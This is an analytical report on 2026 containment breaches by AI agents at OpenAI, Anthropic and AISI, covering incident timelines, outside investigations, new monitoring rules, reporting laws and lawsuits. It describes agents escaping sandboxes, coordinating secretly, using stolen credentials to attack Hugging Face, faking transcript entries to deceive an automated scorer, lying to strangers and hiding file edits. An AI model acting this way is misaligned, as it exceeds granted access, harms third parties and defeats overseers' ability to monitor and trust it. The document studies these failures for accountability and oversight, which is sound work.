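Written scope works only partly for AI systems. A human tester who signs a scope document learns the limits and accepts the consequences of ignoring them. A prompt can tell an AI system the limits, and Anthropic now wants its test partners to state them there, but the system can't accept legal or professional consequences as a human tester does. In AISI's replays, an explicit ban on attacking stopped Mythos 5 in most samples but not all, a record that would be unacceptable for a penetration testing firm. A lab that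 uses written scope for an agent should therefore also enforce it with a network rule.

Agents have a worse record on the duty to stop and report. In OpenAI's July incident, investigators found no agent that alerted a human. Professional testers who find a stranger's passwords know that carrying on could end their careers. An agent has no comparable reason to stop, so the surrounding software has to end the run when the agent leaves its scope, and a person has to report the incident.

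Prosecution doesn't transfer to AI models at all, which leaves a gap. The CFAA defines a person broadly enough to include companies and any "legal or other entity", but no court has treated a language model as one. Prosecutors could instead charge the people who ran the agent. For some of its offences, the Computer Misuse Act counts causing an act as doing it, and Morris was liable for what his worm did on machines he had never touched. But Morris intended the worm to enter them. Anthropic's staff believed that their models were contained, so they neither intended the access nor knew about it. The basic access offence requires intent in America and both intent and knowledge in Britain. Even gross carelessness about whether an agent can get out would not meet either requirement.

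The Linux maintainers' response would be easier to apply. They could not discipline a student in Minnesota, so they refused the whole university's work until it improved its supervision. A code-hosting site or package registry could likewise close an AI lab's accounts until the lab showed that its tests were under control. The site or registry would not need to establish what information the model had, or wait for someone to be hurt.

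## How AI companies and outside investigators judged the breaches of 2026

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed four times that agents were getting past their limits. The company's August technical report on the incident gives enough dates and times to judge each decision by what people knew when they made it.

### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally set an agent an impossible task. It had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch the files. Agents began leaving each other notes on the server on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI records that, around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of agents going online without permission. Axios'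 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI describes no damage that the team could have seen at the time, but two problems were discovered later. On 26 May, agents had found six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to write to that site, so the breach had already reached another organisation. Training also continued while the message board and the route to the internet were open. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training during that period, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of its training runs.

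On 27 June a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the run did not have to stop. They could see that agents had crossed a boundary, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew of any harm. The day before, agents had made themselves administrators of the server and created accounts that would outlast their own runs, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

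OpenAI responded more strongly only after an outage. The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. On 6 July it told the software's maker, JFrog, and brought a rebuilt server online, and on 7 July it resumed its cyber tests. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. Agents regained access to the internet less than two days after the rebuild.

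OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July and were running commands there by the afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to administering several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

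At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about an attack on OpenAI itself led staff to end the testing. They began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those roughly five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server in their own evidence. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

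OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. That is a fair description of May, when a team had seen only fragments, but it is less convincing for 27 June, when the responders already understood the essential facts and decided to accept them. OpenAI's reaction grew with the damage that staff could see: no recorded intervention in May, advice to carry on in June, a repair after the outage, and a shutdown once agents had attacked the company's own cloud. Visible damage was a poor guide because the agents had spent weeks finding routes and sharing techniques before they caused any.

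### What each organisation treated as serious

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. There is strong evidence that the impossible tasks contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

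But it is harder to accept that the combination was rare. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed forbidden infrastructure during part of a training run that helped produce the main model. If training was making this behaviour more common, other circumstances could probably have set it off too. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI had shown little self-reflection about its decision-making, safety culture or approach to alignment. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

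OpenAI also pointed out that the incident had not affected its products or its customers' data. That matters to its customers, but it is a weak measure of the incident's severity because the main victim was another company.

In September, Anthropic called its own four incidents serious and more severe than any misbehaviour it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment. It cited as mitigating facts that the models pursued only their assigned exercise, that each worked alone, and that none tried to hide evidence of what it had done. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

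OpenAI's case was worse by the same criteria. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but hundreds of them organised themselves, and some faked entries in their own records. The comparison is useful because it is based on what the agents did, whereas the damage depended partly on which outside systems happened to be vulnerable.

The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), wrote in October that its July incident had caused no real-world harm but "was still a serious incident". Irregular put much less weight on the models' behaviour.

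The judgements also changed over time. Anthropic explained in September that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. A company can avoid this problem by announcing the facts first and explaining the causes later. In July, METR had proposed a similar approach, in which short initial investigations establish basic facts and are followed by full ones that could take weeks or months.

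### The reviewers inside OpenAI

OpenAI submitted its investigation and repairs to two of its own permanent bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI names both bodies in its technical report but does not say what either concluded.

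When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a model's release. This power was of little use in July 2026, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. The danger arose in an internal test, and the staff on call decided whether to continue it.

CrowdStrike, a large security company, checked the main findings and helped identify improvements. OpenAI hired it to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way, partly because it can help keep the investigators' reports confidential in a later lawsuit. The public has no separate report from CrowdStrike, so it cannot judge how thorough the work was.

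### Six days at OpenAI

On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues published the METR and Redwood Research report on the agents' behaviour. They had reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The extra days gave the researchers much more evidence. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90 per cent of agents' activity on that board from 7 to 13 July. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

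The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, but several others are missing. Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Their scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

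The outside investigators' data officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all of it came from 7 July or later. It left out the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's cloud on 19 July. The investigators therefore judged the agents but not the staff who let the run continue on 27 June or restarted testing on 7 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of their work and state whether the removals affected their conclusions. They reported that, apart from the gaps they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. One of the marked gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

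The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they valued at roughly $400,000, and raised the limits on how fast they could use it. They could not have analyzed so much material in six days without this, so the depth of the investigation depended on OpenAI's help as well as its permission.

### Access by invitation

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and argue that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable. Their findings support this. OpenAI explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find the solutions to the tasks online, but the outside researchers found that, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers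 obtained by cheating.

This changes what OpenAI needs to fix, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them and try to deceive the examiner.

Critics mostly praised the researchers but objected to the terms. They pointed out that if OpenAI disliked a report, it could decline to invite the same people next time. Some wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. They also wanted a law requiring AI companies to submit to investigation after any incident above a set level of severity.

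The NTSB is a federal agency independent of the airlines and their regulator. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it publishes its own view of the probable cause without needing their approval. It still relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, and it can only recommend changes; the regulator decides whether to impose them. Its full investigations commonly take a year or more, whereas Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after signing their agreement.

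A similar agency for AI would solve the problem of access and stop companies from choosing the questions or the dates, but it would not by itself make anyone act on the answers. The voluntary arrangement has the advantage of speed, since a lab may have replaced the models involved long before a year has passed. A lab could still agree to a quick voluntary review during a slower compulsory one.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR

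Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents was broader. It ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their role would include reporting incidents and checking that the company kept to its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on this basis. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove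 certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Two METR reports from that autumn show why the power to redact matters, though neither was an investigation of the breaches. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their text. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

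Deeper access probably led to more redaction because the evaluators saw more secrets. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers had to trust its judgement where they might otherwise have checked it. The same could happen in a breach investigation, because explaining the cause may involve details of how the company trains its models.

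Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. He suggests that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

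Money is less clearly a problem, because METR does not take payment from companies for this kind of assessment and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges is right about authority, though. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, although doing so during an awkward investigation would be embarrassing.

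### New rules for stopping a test

Since July, OpenAI has been writing rules that would make decisions like that of 27 June depend less on the judgement of whoever is on call. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its safety incident plan. The procedure will list triggers by severity and set a required response for each level. OpenAI's examples of triggers are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls.

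None of these triggers requires damage, and the first covers failed attempts, which staff would have to escalate even though they do not count as breaches. The agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May would have set off the first trigger, and the notes of 12 May the second. If someone had noticed either one, OpenAI would have had about two months' warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

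OpenAI wants its expanded monitors, which read models' written reasoning, to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

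The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof, because a run now stops unless staff rule out the alert within 30 minutes. In June the run continued because nobody on call saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule would have stopped it, because the responders had confirmed that the alert was real. If the rule had covered the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have had until 12:33 to rule it out, more than two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

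The drawback is more interruptions. In an invented example, 20 of 100,000 test runs contain a real attempt to get out. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of real attempts and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would produce 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. After so many false alerts, staff could come to expect the next one to be false too. Anthropic's reviewers made that mistake with some of its training environments, and the time limit alone would not prevent it at OpenAI.

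OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A kind of behaviour is easier to catch after it has been seen once, so this is only modest evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses.

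Anthropic has automated more of the decision. Its classifier monitors for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects this behavior, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so no one has to decide within half an hour whether to let the agent continue.

The outside organisations that test unreleased Anthropic models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to meet similar conditions. The tester writes the limits into the prompt and also gives them to a monitor, which follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside the limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the limits.

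Anthropic asked testers to commit to these conditions, which it can enforce mainly by deciding who gets its models. The conditions do not apply to ordinary customers, whose models come with the full safeguards.

### Who has the power to stop

OpenAI's two safety bodies are permanent, but both deal with safety in general rather than containment in particular. The table compares them and the outside researchers with a biosafety committee and the NTSB.

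| Body | Who does the work | How it gets evidence | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safety leaders at OpenAI | From inside the company | Make recommendations to management |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the OpenAI Foundation's board | From the company | Oversee safety practices and, with the full board, delay a release |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Outside researchers | From what OpenAI supplied | Publish answers to seven agreed questions, subject to redaction |
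| METR at Anthropic since October | Outside researchers | Through access like an employee's, for as long as Anthropic allows it | Publish conclusions, subject to redaction |
| Institutional biosafety committee | At least five members, two of them from outside | By assessing projects before they start and reviewing incidents | Refuse to approve a project |
| NTSB | Government investigators | By legal compulsion if necessary | Publish findings and recommendations, but not order changes |

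Of these bodies, only the biosafety committee routinely decides whether a risky piece of work may begin. An AI lab could similarly have a committee with outside members approve each high-risk test, including its internet access and the safeguards that testers plan to switch off. The committee could not review thousands of individual runs, but it could approve a type of test once and review it again whenever a more capable model arrived. AISI needed such a check because it had kept relying on a judgement about internet access that it had made for earlier models.

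The same committee could decide when a test may resume. OpenAI's new procedure is supposed to settle who may pause a test and who approves a restart. On 7 July the company restarted its tests with a rebuilt server, before the leaders responsible for incident response knew that the agents had been working together.

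## What the law requires to be reported, and the case against OpenAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each chose when to announce their incidents and what to tell the public. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to a public authority, and New York will from January 2027. Most of these requirements apply only when somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous, so a clear containment breach may not have to be reported.

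California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of it, including the definition of what developers must report. In the EU, the duty to report comes from the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose models, sets out one way to meet that duty.

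| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Is injury or damage required? | Yes, except where a model deceives its developer | The same | Yes under the Act; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type |
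| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

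### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
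4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. An escape from a sandbox could count as evading control, but it would still have to threaten harm on that scale.

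Suppose an agent escapes containment and wipes a company's records, causing a loss of $200 million. If nobody is injured, the developer probably would not have to report it, because the loss is well under $1 billion. It also would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was injured as a result.

California's legislators knowingly left such cases out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, records that they addressed opponents' objections partly by limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

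### The deception clause

Only the fourth kind of incident can cover a harmless breach, because it requires no injury. It covers few of the breaches of 2026, because the model has to deceive its own developer. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent lied to strangers on GitHub, which would not count. It is doubtful whether deceiving an outside tester would count either, although labs rely on outside testers for some of their riskiest work.

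The deception must also be aimed at controls or monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. A scorer is meant to measure performance, so lawyers could argue over whether it is part of the developer's monitoring.

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that edited files without permission is a closer fit, because it hid the edits from Anthropic, its developer, by keeping them out of the change history. But Anthropic would have to decide whether a few hidden edits demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 gives no test for this, and each developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

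The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. If a lab tells a model to escape and conceal the fact, and the model succeeds, the lab does not have to report it. That is sensible, because a lab that had to report every such success might stop looking for deception. ExploitGym, however, is designed to elicit hacking, so the exception would not cover an agent that deceived its developer during that test, even though the developer had switched off safeguards and asked for an attack.

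### Other duties under SB 53

A breach that is not a critical safety incident can still matter under SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A harmless escape might appear in such a summary, but only if the developer thought it relevant.

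If a breach revealed that a large developer had not followed its own framework, California could seek a penalty without proving that anyone was hurt. This part of the law has already led to a complaint about OpenAI, though not over the July incident. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not publish them when it released its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

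### What New York changed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" more broadly. According to the copy on Counsel Stack, a legal database, an incident could be the escape of a model's weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, or the critical failure of a technical or administrative control. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt, so a sandbox escape could have qualified. The amended Act replaced this definition with California's four categories.

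New York kept a shorter deadline than California, 72 hours rather than 15 days. Under the New York Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the developer knew.

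### The European code

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches are not on that list, but companies that sign the code of practice agree to report within five days if their model was involved in a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights.

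The code defines exfiltration to include a model merely gaining access to its own weights in secure storage. In California, the developer would have to report the same event only if it caused an injury. The attack on Hugging Face was plainly a cyberattack, so by the code's wording it was the sort of event that developers should report.

The European duty to report is uncertain for two reasons. The code gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own, so a company could argue that a breach without one of the Act's listed harms is not a serious incident. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions, but under the code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. It is unclear which approach would govern a research model like OpenAI's, which the company never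 meant to sell. The case is simpler for a marketed model, because the code treats versions of it with few or no safeguards as the same model.

European reports must explain more than American ones. Reports in California and New York must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Under the European code, the first report must also describe the chain of events and the harm. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing under the code.

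Signing the code is optional. A developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI ended the test.

### A harmless escape under each law

Suppose a developer operates in California and New York and sells its models in Europe. During a hacking test, one of the models breaches containment by exploiting a flaw in its sandbox and reaching the company's internal network. It opens no files and contacts no other machine, and a monitor ends the run after four minutes.

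**California** would not require a report. Nobody was hurt, there was no catastrophe, and exploiting a software flaw is not in itself deception.

The result would be the same under New York's law from January 2027, because it uses the same definition. Under the original bill, the developer would have had to consider whether the failed sandbox was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

**The European Union** probably would not require a report either. The model did break through a security barrier, but the breach is hard to call serious because the model reached no data and the weights stayed where they were. It better fits the code's definition of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers do not have to report a near miss by itself. They include data on it only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to it.

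If the model had first sent the monitor false readings to make the run look idle, and an engineer had noticed by chance, the duty to report in California and New York would depend on whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably decide either way. The breach is the same in both versions, and the model touched nothing outside in either. The US rules on select agents are stricter because they require a report whenever an agent gets past the primary barrier.

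### Whether anyone reported the July events

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or any other company filed a report under SB 53 about the summer's events. A filing would be hard to discover because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027 will be anonymized and aggregated.

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the hack. SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, saying in August that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the bill before it passed (Constantin, 2026,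 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Which events had to be reported would have mattered more than how quickly. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents to the attack and sooner than any of the three laws would have required. But its responders had confirmed on 27 June that agents were getting past their limits. If harmless breaches had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June on New York's timetable, by 2 July on the code's five-day timetable and by 12 July on California's. The first two deadlines fell before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so a regulator would have had a chance to act, though it might not have done so in time.

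### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials and private groups turned to older laws instead. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly says the company had "released" the experimental model, which was being tested internally. Lotz's (2026) *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group also accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control.

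On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing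 health information.

This law suits cases where damage is hard to prove. Private plaintiffs have to show they lost money or property, but the attorney general does not, and a statement can violate the law if it is likely to deceive the public. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the July incident. If the state can produce a clear public promise of constant oversight, OpenAI will have difficulty reconciling it with that admission. The claim about culture is harder to prove, because the same facts are consistent with ordinary carelessness.

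To win the nuisance claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. The state argues that unsafe tests endanger every computer connected to the internet and force other people to pay for protection. California courts can order a defendant to remove a hazard before it injures more people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes, including homes where no child had been poisoned. Lead paint stays on the wall, where inspectors can find it, but OpenAI has since rebuilt its sandboxes, so the state will need to show that a danger remains.

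The state wants the court to stop the alleged unfair practices, order OpenAI to abate the nuisance and restore money that people and organisations lost. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

### OpenAI's answer

In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for finding and disclosing misalignment. It also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and said it would keep working with the attorney general.

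Much of the defence of OpenAI is fair. OpenAI disclosed the July incident quickly and in unusual detail, and some of the strongest evidence against the company comes from its own report. Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's culture is the whole explanation. However, other labs' failures do little to show that OpenAI could not have foreseen the incident. If every lab knows that capable agents look for ways round their limits, each lab has more reason to expect this and to monitor its tests.

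The independent report by Wijk and colleagues also covers less than OpenAI's statement implies. Its agreed scope excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response, both of which are central to the state's case.

### What the figure of 80 counts

The most widely reported allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all of them and says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

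OpenAI's statement refers to "misaligned model activity", while the state refers to loss of control. An agent that invents figures for a spreadsheet is misaligned, but its operator can still stop it. SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, so it is unclear from the law which events count as loss of control.

The count also depends on the unit. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Anthropic reported four incidents involving seven runs, but included only runs in which a model gained access to somebody else's systems. OpenAI counted the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, although it involved about 700 agents and, by Hugging Face's count, roughly 17,600 actions. If OpenAI's figure uses Anthropic's definition, it is 20 times Anthropic's total and very alarming. If it includes failed attempts and minor departures from instructions, it may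 mainly reflect how thoroughly OpenAI searched its records. The number of reportable losses of control could be zero under SB 53, because the law requires an injury.

The figure has limited bearing on the penalties. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count violations in other ways. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under California's consumer laws by counting each of the company's misleading communications about medical implants. OpenAI's largest potential penalties may likewise come from counting its promises about safety.

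The state's argument about missing details is therefore stronger than its argument from the total number of incidents. To judge the 80 incidents, a court would need to know what limit applied in each, what the agent reached, whose system it was, and how the incident ended. OpenAI could publish that information with the technical secrets removed, as Anthropic largely did for its four incidents. If it doesn't, the state can ask the court to order it to disclose the information. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December 2026.

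## Whether a breach should be judged when no harm is shown

When a review body finds a breach but no damage, it can close the file or judge the breach itself. Biosafety regulators routinely judge releases that make nobody ill, and the Linux maintainers penalised a university over patches that did no damage. On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had crossed a boundary and let the test continue. The case for judging a harmless breach has four premises:

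1. Whether a breach causes harm depends partly on luck.
2. A barrier that has failed once may fail again, and a few harmless failures say little about the next one.
3. Breaches that a lab tolerates come to seem normal.
4. Investigators can miss harm that has already happened.

If these premises are true, a lack of known harm is weak evidence that a breach was minor, and a lab that waits for harm will often act too late. The premises do not determine how severely anyone should be punished, and most objections are about punishment.

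### Luck and proportion

In the 1970s the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel drew attention to what they called moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more. Yet they also tend to accept the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors they control. Neither driver controlled where the child was, so on this principle they deserve equal blame.

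Luck of this kind affected the breaches of 2026. The systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package apparently all belonged to security companies. The model's conduct would have been the same if a hospital had installed it. Booth (2026) likewise writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the attack on Hugging Face had limited immediate consequences, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

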